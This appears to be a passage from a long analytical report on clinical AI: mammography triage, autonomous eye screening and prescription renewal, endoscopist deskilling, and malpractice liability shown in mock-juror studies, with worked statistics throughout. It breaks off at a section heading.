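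The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with the help of an AI program. In the AI group, the program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also had the program's advice on the images.

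If about one mammogram in ten scores 10, mammograms need an average of 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45% fewer. The actual reduction was 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, without a significant rise in false alarms.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that women benefit, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists missed some of these, and others grew too fast for screening to catch. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result did meet the researchers' goal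 of showing that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures need care because of how researchers calculate them:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%. Most of the improvement comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening, and sensitivity would have risen even if all of them had been harmless. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, or about one for every seven extra cancers found. Most of the extra cancers were invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit. Without AI, they might well have been found at the next screening, when they were larger. Results from later screening rounds,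 and eventually data on deaths, would show whether finding them earlier benefits patients.

The MASAI trial succeeded where the mammography software of the 2000s had failed. The older software added marks to every image but left the radiologists' routine unchanged. In MASAI, the AI also marked images, and its score was used to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from this sorting and how much from better marks.

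Researchers have also tried using AI as an extra reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had noticed anything. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists plus AI did better than conventional reading. The radiologists couldn't rely on the software while they searched the images, but they saved no time.

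A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so its results support replacing one of two readers for low-risk images, but not both. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* gives some idea of how many cancers might be missed without the last reader. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version did so for 93.5%. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a programme in which nobody read the lower-scoring images would miss about 8 of these cancers per 10,000 women with the older version and 4 with the newer one. Radiologists would have about nine-tenths fewer images to read. With either version, only about 45% of interval cancers got the top score, so the software would not have prompted a second reading of the rest.

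### Eye exams and prescriptions without a doctor

Programs that screen for diabetic eye disease work without anyone reading the images, and either refer the patient to a specialist or advise another test later. In the trial that led to IDx-DR's approval, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) found that the program had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% in primary care clinics.

An eye doctor might detect more disease than an AI program with a sensitivity of 87%, but many patients never see one. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye exam during a clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone offered the AI exam had completed it, while only 22% of the others had seen an eye doctor. Among 100 people with the disease, the program would find 87 if it examined them all, while an eye doctor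 who never missed a case would find 22 if only 22% of them came. This assumes that the program works as well in young people as it did in the adults in the earlier trial, but it could do much worse and still find more cases.

Those figures cover only the disease the program looks for. An eye doctor may also notice glaucoma or a tumour, and a patient whose AI exam is clear may think his eyes are completely healthy. Clinics can reduce this risk by explaining what the exam leaves out. They also need a plan for photographs the program can't grade, which were common in the Thai clinics.

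In January 2026, Utah began a pilot with Doctronic that removes the doctor from a decision about treatment. A patient who already has a prescription answers a chatbot's questions, and the chatbot renews the prescription or passes the request to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes those with a high risk of abuse. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the chatbot handles that class alone.

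A review of 250 prescription renewals can rule out frequent mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors find no mistakes in n renewals, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. For 250 renewals that is 1.2%, or 120 mistakes in 10,000. Most might be trivial, but another month of the same dose could harm a patient whose kidneys have started to fail, and he may feel well and answer every question truthfully. To be 95% confident that such mistakes affect fewer than one renewal in 1,000, doctors would have to review about 3,000 without finding any.

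Prescription renewals by doctors may not be much safer than the chatbot's. A busy doctor can approve a renewal with one click, without opening the patient's record, and a patient who waits a week for approval may run out of blood-pressure tablets. The Utah medical board's objections would be easier to assess if the state randomly assigned renewal requests to the chatbot or a doctor and counted the dangerous renewals, missed doses and hospital visits in each group.

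### The case for removing the doctor, and the case against

The case for removing the doctor is strongest where the question is narrow, the input is standard and a mistake does little harm, such as causing an unnecessary appointment. It is even stronger when patients would otherwise go without care. Eye screening meets all of these conditions. Requiring a doctor to approve each result would put many patients back on waiting lists where they had never been seen. It would also do little to improve accuracy unless the doctor was much better at correcting the program's mistakes than most doctors in these trials have been.

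Removing the doctor also makes it harder to avoid testing the tool. When a doctor has the final say, the maker can blame a bad result on the doctor's failure to check, and a regulator can accept less evidence about the software. If the software works alone, its maker has to show that it is accurate on its own.

The first argument against letting an AI tool decide alone is that it doesn't receive all the information a doctor does. Brodeur and colleagues tested only text, and they note that doctors also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is. The Kenyan clinical officer who found a baby's heart defect needed both the tool's prompt and a stethoscope. In general diagnosis, where any such clue might matter, good performance on simulated cases is not yet enough to justify letting a program decide alone.

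A faulty program can also harm far more people than one doctor with a blind spot, because it can affect patients at every clinic that uses it before anyone notices. A program's accuracy can also fall over time, as it did with the Scottish abdominal-pain program, or from one hospital to the next, as with Epic's sepsis model. If no doctor looks at the cases, nobody is in a position to notice the decline. By then, doctors may also be out of practice at the task, which the next section discusses.

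A clinic can detect a rise in an AI program's error rate without having a doctor approve every result. Suppose an eye-screening service examines 20,000 people a year and has an eye doctor read the photographs of a random 5% of them without seeing the program's answers, so that those answers can't influence her. If the program's error rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the number of errors among those 1,000 people would rise from about 30 to about 60, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance.

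## What happens to doctors' skills

An eye doctor who audits an AI screening program has to be able to read the photographs herself, but she may have become worse at it if the program has read nearly all of them for years. In a 2026 survey of US health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Most of the research that measures skill, rather than worry, comes from colonoscopy.

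### Lost skills, skills never learned and lapses of attention

Deskilling means losing an ability by letting a tool do the work. For example, a doctor who used to spot small growths in the bowel may no longer be able to after years of following a program's marks. "Never-skilling" means not learning the ability at all, as when a trainee never learns to spot the growths because the program always does it. "Mis-skilling" means learning the tool's errors. If a program regularly misses flat growths, a trainee may come to believe that they are harmless. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the three terms together.

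In that paper, mis-skilling also includes a single case of over-reliance, such as a doctor dropping a correct diagnosis after wrong advice from an AI tool. The term fits better if the doctor later makes the same mistake without the tool.

A doctor can also do worse without a tool even if she has lost no skill. If she is used to a program drawing boxes around growths, she may search less carefully when it is off. A reminder might fix that, whereas a lost skill needs retraining and a skill never learned has to be taught. Researchers can't tell these problems apart if they only count the growths she finds.

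### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. It excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, to give staff time to get used to the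 software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

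The last column of the table is puzzling because endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on AI days, a lower rate than before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. The same gain here, with nothing else changed, would have raised the rate to about 36%. The endoscopists may have become less careful on AI days too, or the software may have helped less than usual. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the 6-point drop has nothing to do with skill.

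### Objections to the Polish study

A before-and-after comparison reflects everything that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload might explain the drop. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and some of the extra ones replaced screening, so the endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less.

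The change in patients is a bigger problem. Those examined later were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the result barely changed. But they could not adjust for unrecorded factors, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study had no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Those data might have shown whether the endoscopists had started to hurry.

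Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change of habit more likely. Budzyń and colleagues used the same experience to argue that the endoscopists' skills would not have changed so quickly for unrelated reasons. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that if AI did cause the drop, it did so mostly by affecting the endoscopists' attention. The researchers' explanation is that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on.

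The centre with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, lost 12.1 points, and the two with the lowest rates lost much less. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, concluded that the best performers are at the greatest risk. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, because unusually good months are usually followed by more ordinary ones, with or without AI. The five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4% and the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%, which also looks like regression to the mean. However, this can't easily explain why the overall average fell, because nobody chose the centres for having high detection rates at the start.

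Endoscopists found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, at about the same rate, 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. They found six cancers before and eight after. Siddique found this reassuring, since large growths are easier to see. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the confidence interval runs from about 0.03 fewer per examination to 0.03 more, so the study can't rule out a fall of nearly half in detection.

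Several doctors wrote to the journal about the study. In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had meant to generate a hypothesis, and they asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial involving Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

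| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish endoscopists did examinations without AI, they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. They suggest that the harm may be temporary and disappear once people stop using the tool, which would be consistent with a lapse of attention.

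The two results also conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp ran from 24% lower after AI to 12% higher. The lower end would mean a drop of about 5 percentage points, close to the 6-point drop in Poland. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which a less careful doctor is most likely to miss.

The results from Japan are harder to explain as a temporary lapse. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a single centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of its examination rooms had AI, so the endoscopists alternated between working with and without it, much as in Poland. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it.

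The learning curves show a running total. In a simple version with a 25% detection target, the endoscopist gains 0.75 for each examination that finds an adenoma and loses 0.25 for each one that doesn't. Someone who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 examinations ends at +5, and someone who finds them in 20 ends at −5. The line climbs while the endoscopist beats the target, and a decline in skill would bend it downwards.

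Among endoscopists who had a detection rate of at least 25% before AI, the rate in examinations without AI rose faster over the three years. For the others, it didn't change significantly. The endoscopists with the higher initial rates may have learned from the software's marks, but three years of ordinary practice could also have improved their detection and masked some harm caused by AI.

In the Japanese data, endoscopists found slightly more high-grade adenomas without AI than with it (79 against 72) and about twice as many invasive cancers (31 against 16). Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, saw another danger here and suggested that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, too large for the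 software to make much difference, so the two groups of patients had probably differed in some way that the matching missed. That seems the likelier explanation, though it also shows that matched groups can still differ widely.

### When AI would lower detection overall

Suppose the Polish drop is real and lasts for as long as endoscopists keep using AI. A hospital that uses it for some examinations then gains on those and loses on the rest:

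net change = (gain with AI × share of examinations with AI) − (loss without AI × share of examinations without AI)

With a gain of 8.1 points and a loss of 6.0, the result is:

| Share of examinations without AI | Net change in detection |
|---|---|
| 0% | +8.1 points |
| 25% | +4.6 |
| 50% | +1.1 |
| 57% | 0 |
| 75% | −2.5 |

The break-even point is 8.1 ÷ (8.1 + 6.0), or about 57%. A hospital that does more than 57% of its examinations without AI would find fewer patients with adenomas than if it had never bought the software.

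This is only an illustration, and it doesn't fit the Polish centres. They did 47% of their later examinations without AI. At that share, the illustration gives a net gain of 1.5 points, but their overall detection rate fell by 4.5 points.

The size of the loss is very uncertain. The break-even point ranges from 44% to 84% across the Polish confidence interval, and if the Norwegian result is right, there may be no lasting loss. The loss probably depends on how often doctors use the tool. An endoscopist who has AI for one examination in ten is unlikely to become as careless without it as one who has it for nine in ten.

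The gain may be smaller than 8.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues point out that in many trials the endoscopists working without AI may have been using it on other patients. If that lowered their detection by the full 6.0 points, the true gain over doctors who had never used AI would be only 2.1 points, and the break-even point would be 2.1 ÷ 8.1, or 26%. Some hospitals see no gain. Zhou reports that detection at Stanford was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres that already found many adenomas, showed no clear improvement in the detection rate either.

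The formula also gives every adenoma equal weight. Most of the extra adenomas that AI finds are tiny, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

### If the tool is always available

Losing a skill may not matter if nobody needs it any more. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when software reliably spots growths, an endoscopist can spend less effort watching every frame and more exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to remove. They compare this to calculators and autopilots. They say the Polish study shows reallocation already happening, but the study didn't record how endoscopists used any attention they saved. If endoscopists had exposed more of the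 bowel on AI days, detection should have gone up.

Lost skill is harmless only if the tool works whenever a doctor needs it. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire, quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned about cyber-attacks and IT failures. Short outages do little damage in colonoscopy. If the software were down for 1% of examinations, a 6-point drop in those examinations would lower the overall rate by 0.06 points, and the clinic could postpone many of them anyway. An outage matters far more in an emergency department, where patients can't wait.

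Doctors can also lose access to a tool permanently. Stanford stopped using its colonoscopy software after a three-month trial, and a doctor may move to a clinic that never had any. The longer people have depended on a tool, the worse losing it could be. Lenharo describes a group of accountants who lost an automated system after using it for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. No study has followed doctors for that long.

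Detection software has brought smaller and less consistent gains for sessile serrated lesions than for ordinary adenomas. These lesions look quite different from adenomas and can also turn into cancer. Pedersen and colleagues note that the software in their trial may not have learned to recognise the abnormal tissue that develops in inflammatory bowel disease. The software also can't mark a growth behind a fold that the camera never passed. An endoscopist who has stopped searching for herself will miss more of these abnormalities, even when the software is working as designed.

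Somebody also has to check the tool's output. With AI, endoscopists remove roughly 11% to 39% more polyps that could never have become cancer, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. Each removal carries a small risk, and a doctor can avoid an unnecessary one only if she recognises that the polyp the tool has marked is harmless. The case for giving doctors the final say depends on them keeping this kind of skill.

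Finally, new doctors have to manage without the skill or learn it from somebody who still has it. Tanner quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health on his colleagues, who, unlike new doctors, trained without AI: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Cleveland, is less worried because he has seen a similar fear fade. When surgeons began to operate through small incisions with cameras and robots, he worried that younger colleagues would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He told the same meeting that, fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

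His example shows that a profession can give up an old skill once a better technique covers the emergencies too. But keyhole surgeons still do the operation themselves, and they had to master a difficult new skill. An endoscopist who waits for a box to appear may not be learning anything in exchange. Chehade's worry was also sensible before the technique caught up, and surgeons still sometimes have to switch to an open operation.

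### Trainees

Beginners have the most to gain from a detection tool. The inexperienced Norwegians improved by 7.6 points with AI, while their experienced colleagues didn't improve. *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality* reports a Japanese trial by Yamaguchi, Shimoda and colleagues in which six trainees examined 231 patients. The trainees worked in pairs with experts so that the researchers could see what the trainees had overlooked. They missed 38.6% of adenomas without AI and 25.6% with it.

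Those results measure how trainees perform with the tool on, and a trainee could get them without learning anything. The Norwegian trial also tested inexperienced endoscopists without AI after they had used it. They did about as well as they had without it at the beginning, after adjustment for differences between patients. Their last examinations came about 17 months after their first, on average, and they might have expected to improve in that time. AI may have held them back, or they may already have learned most of what practice could teach them. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which is too few to tell.

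In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists in Krakow who had trained with AI did better in their later, independent work than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six endoscopists, so one or two gifted trainees could account for the difference.

AI may do more for trainees as a teacher than as an assistant. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes an experiment in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with a computer aid scored 52 on average, those taught by an expert scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, 45 first-year residents studied for an hour a day. One group used textbooks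 and medical websites, one used ChatGPT-4o, and one used ChatGPT-4o and spent an hour a week with a senior doctor who corrected its answers. The group with the senior doctor did best. Correcting the chatbot's errors may have protected these residents from mis-skilling, but no group had the senior doctor without the chatbot, so the doctor's teaching may explain the result.

The clearest experiment on failing to learn comes from outside medicine. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task, let half of them use an AI assistant, and then tested what they had learned. Lenharo reports that average scores were 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, and that the engineers who had used it did particularly badly at diagnosing errors. A junior doctor who lets a chatbot work out the diagnosis might also learn less, but a single coding session is weak evidence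 about years of medical training.

*Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons from aviation, suggests keeping AI from trainees until they have basic competence, and then monitoring their skills. Patients treated by beginners would therefore go without the tool when it helps most. A teaching hospital could reduce this drawback by having the trainee search first, then switching the software on before the patient leaves the table.

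### Regular practice without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov ask for sessions without AI during training. These ideas are sensible, but nobody has shown that they work. "There is no established solution against deskilling right now," Mori told Lenharo.

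The Polish study gives reason to doubt that scheduling regular practice without AI is enough to preserve doctors' skills. Its endoscopists did nearly half of their examinations without AI, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their detection rate still fell. If the cause was a lapse of attention, doctors may also need to know that someone is measuring the examinations they do without AI, or to get feedback on what they missed.

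Practicing without AI on real patients also leads to missed adenomas, which simulation avoids. If AI really adds 8.1 percentage points to the detection rate, switching it off for one examination in ten means that about 8 in every 1,000 patients leave with an adenoma that the doctor would have found with AI.

Separate records of examinations done without AI would take years to reveal a decline in one endoscopist's skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 examinations without AI before the fall and as many after it. An endoscopist who does 100 a year without AI would take about eight years to provide the second set. A department could pool its endoscopists' results to detect a fall sooner, but this wouldn't show which of them had got worse. To find that out, it could test each endoscopist once a year on the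 same recorded examinations, with the AI off and a known number of adenomas to find.

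## Who is blamed when the doctor and the tool disagree

The doctor who makes the final decision usually also carries the legal risk. In most US states, clinicians and hospitals that use an AI tool remain liable when a patient is harmed, according to Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI, quoted in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). That risk can affect how a doctor treats the tool's advice, because some mistakes are likely to bring her more blame than others.

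### Malpractice and the standard of care

Malpractice is harm that a clinician causes a patient through careless treatment. To win a lawsuit, the patient generally has to prove that:

1. the doctor owed him a duty of care
2. she fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct a court expects of a reasonably careful clinician in the same situation
3. this failure caused his injury

Suppose a radiologist misses a small tumour and the patient dies a year later. She owed him a duty of care because she was reading his scan. His family must also show that a careful radiologist would have reported the tumour and that earlier treatment would probably have helped. Careful radiologists miss some tumours, so a wrong reading is not malpractice in itself. Even a careless reading isn't malpractice if the cancer was already untreatable.

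Countries differ in who decides whether the doctor was careful enough. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compares the United States with Germany. In the United States, a jury of ordinary citizens chooses between medical experts hired by the two sides. German courts usually appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case. Both countries used to judge a doctor mainly by what other doctors customarily did, but they now look more at what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge and resources available.

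A useful AI tool could raise the standard of care. If most radiologists used a program that reliably found brain bleeds, a patient could argue that a careful radiologist would have used it too. An AMA brief on state policy lists liability for "the use or non-use of AI tools" among doctors' concerns.

### Liability, responsibility and jurors' reactions

Legal liability means a court can make someone pay for the harm. Moral responsibility depends on whether a person deserves blame, given what she knew and could have done. Jurors are supposed to apply the law, but their reactions to a case may not match either legal liability or moral responsibility.

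Suppose a hospital allows a radiologist one minute per scan, and she dismisses a correct AI flag after a glance. The managers who set that pace may deserve much of the blame, but she signed the report and is an obvious person to sue. A juror who sees the tumour marked on a screen may feel anyone could have spotted it. If the flag had been false, she would have been just as careless, but the patient would have been unharmed and had no case.

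Jurors also know the outcome when they judge a radiologist's decision. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality to jurors, it is hard to persuade them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. An AI flag makes the radiologist's defence even harder, because the software marked the abnormality before the patient came to harm.

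### The four cases

A doctor can follow or reject advice that is right or wrong:

| Doctor's response | Advice | Likely harm | Likely blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it | Right | None from the decision | Little, even if the patient does badly |
| Follows it | Wrong | A missed illness or needless treatment | The doctor, for failing to catch the error, perhaps with some sympathy because the tool was wrong too |
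| Rejects it | Right | A missed illness or delayed treatment | The doctor, probably more heavily, because she dismissed a warning |
| Rejects it | Wrong | None, and she may have prevented some | None, but usually no credit either |

Lawsuits come mostly from the two middle rows of the table, so a jury sees a misleading sample of a doctor's decisions. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a doctor who rejected all 114 flags would be right 98 times and wrong 16 times. The jury would hear about one of the 16 wrong rejections and perhaps nothing about the 98 correct ones.

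### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

In a June 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues measured how much an AI flag adds to the blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public considered two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist had missed lung cancer and the patient died.

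The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the story. Some versions had no AI. In others, an AI system had either missed the abnormality too or flagged it, and some participants also learned the system's error rate. These are the main results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
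| AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the lung cancer, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. In the brain-bleed case, the AI gave the radiologist little protection when it agreed. The share siding with the patient fell from 56% to 50%, a drop that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

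Bernstein calls the extra blame an "AI penalty", but some of it is reasonable. The flag is evidence that the bleed was visible, and it gave the radiologist a reason to look again. That evidence is weaker the more often the software flags healthy scans, since a program that flagged every scan would have flagged this one too.

Jurors therefore need to know how often the tool's flags are wrong. In the example of 1,000 patients, 86% of the flags were false, so a doctor who dismissed one might have acted sensibly. Bettelheim reports that fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they had data on the AI's errors. A lawyer who gave only the example tool's specificity of 90% could lead jurors to think that nine flags in ten were correct.

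The 33% result involved a different error rate, the share of scans the software passes as clear that contain an abnormality. That share was about 0.5% in the same example. Bernstein thinks people assume AI is perfect and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it isn't. That explains why they would forgive a radiologist for contradicting the software. When both missed the bleed, jurors may also have reasoned that it must have been hard to see, because the program seldom misses one.

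### Deferring to the tool and defensive testing

These verdicts give a doctor a reason to follow advice she doubts. Suppose she disagrees with a tool, either mistake would do the patient equal harm, and she wants only to avoid losing a lawsuit. If she wrongly rejects the advice, 73% of jurors will side with the patient. If she wrongly follows it, 50% will. She should then reject the advice only if her confidence in her own judgement is above:

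73 ÷ (73 + 50) = 59%

A doctor thinking only of the patient would reject it at anything above 50%. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because the 50% comes from a story in which the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed. Jurors might be harsher on a doctor who had found the bleed and then changed her mind because the software disagreed.

Doctors face more legal pressure to follow a tool's warning than its all-clear. If the tool marks a scan as clear but the doctor suspects a tumour, she can order another scan with little fear of a lawsuit. Her safest legal course is therefore to investigate whenever she suspects a problem or the tool flags one. Suppose she correctly clears 95% of healthy patients, the tool correctly clears 90%, and their errors are independent. If she investigated every suspicion or flag, she would order further tests for 145 of every 1,000 healthy patients,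 instead of 50 using her judgement alone.

The doctor and the tool would also find more disease together than either would alone. If she detects 85% of tumours and the tool detects 80%, they would detect 97% between them. Some of the extra tests are medically justified, not defensive. A defensive test is one ordered mainly to reduce legal risk when the likely benefit to the patient doesn't justify it.

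To use invented numbers, suppose a flagged patient has a 1% chance of cancer and finding it would be worth $30,000 to him. The expected benefit of a scan is $300. If the scan's price and its harms, such as radiation and worry, add up to $400, the scan isn't worthwhile for him. But if a missed cancer would also cost the doctor an average of $20,000 in legal trouble, the scan saves her an expected $200. The combined benefit of $500 exceeds $400, so she orders the scan.

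Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. But his study measured verdicts, not what doctors order, so it can't show how much defensive testing AI flags cause.

### A second look at the scan

A radiologist might be blamed less if she shows that she took the AI's flag seriously. Bernstein's team tested this in 2026 with 282 participants (*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*). AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the study's invented case, in which the AI flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist reported none. As a result, the patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury.

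Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault when she had reviewed the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when she had reviewed it twice. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for this 22-point difference is roughly 11 to 33 points. The 53% is also close to the 56% who found a radiologist with no AI at fault in the earlier study, so a second review may remove most of the added blame.

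The patient's injury and the wrong report were the same in both versions. Participants were judging the radiologist's effort, which is roughly what the standard of care requires of them. A hospital could adopt and document the practice if its radiologists have time.

A record that a radiologist took a second look also doesn't guarantee that the look was careful. A radiologist who reopens the image for a few seconds may get the same protection in court as one who searches it carefully, though only the careful radiologist is likely to find a bleed.

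### Unusual treatment advice

Treatment advice raises a different problem, because a tool may recommend something most doctors wouldn't do. Some legal scholars feared that malpractice law would discourage doctors from accepting such advice even when it suited the patient better. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested that view in an experiment with 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany, including German physicians.

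Participants imagined a lawsuit by Ella, a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings are easiest to compare when sorted by the dose Ella received:

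| Dose and AI advice | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against its advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, against its advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Americans rated a doctor's decision 0.42 points more reasonable when it matched the AI's advice, whichever dose the doctor gave, and 0.29 points more reasonable when the doctor gave the standard dose, whatever the AI had advised. The AI's advice therefore affected their ratings at least as much as standard medical practice did. German physicians also rated a nonstandard dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, which matters because German courts rely on physicians as experts.

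A doctor who followed unusual advice got about the same rating as one who rejected it and gave the standard dose. Tacconelli's team calls the two ratings statistically equivalent, but its test was loose. It allowed differences of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points among Americans, which is more than the largest gap between any two American averages (0.71). It is safer to conclude that participants showed no clear tendency to punish doctors for following unusual advice.

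The experiment did not vary whether the advice was right, so its four versions differ from the four cases above. Participants also gave ratings rather than verdicts, and every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. Tacconelli's team excluded nearly half of the 2,291 Americans who took part because they failed attention checks or did not finish. Real jurors may be less attentive than the remaining participants, though they have more at stake.

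### From online participants to a real jury

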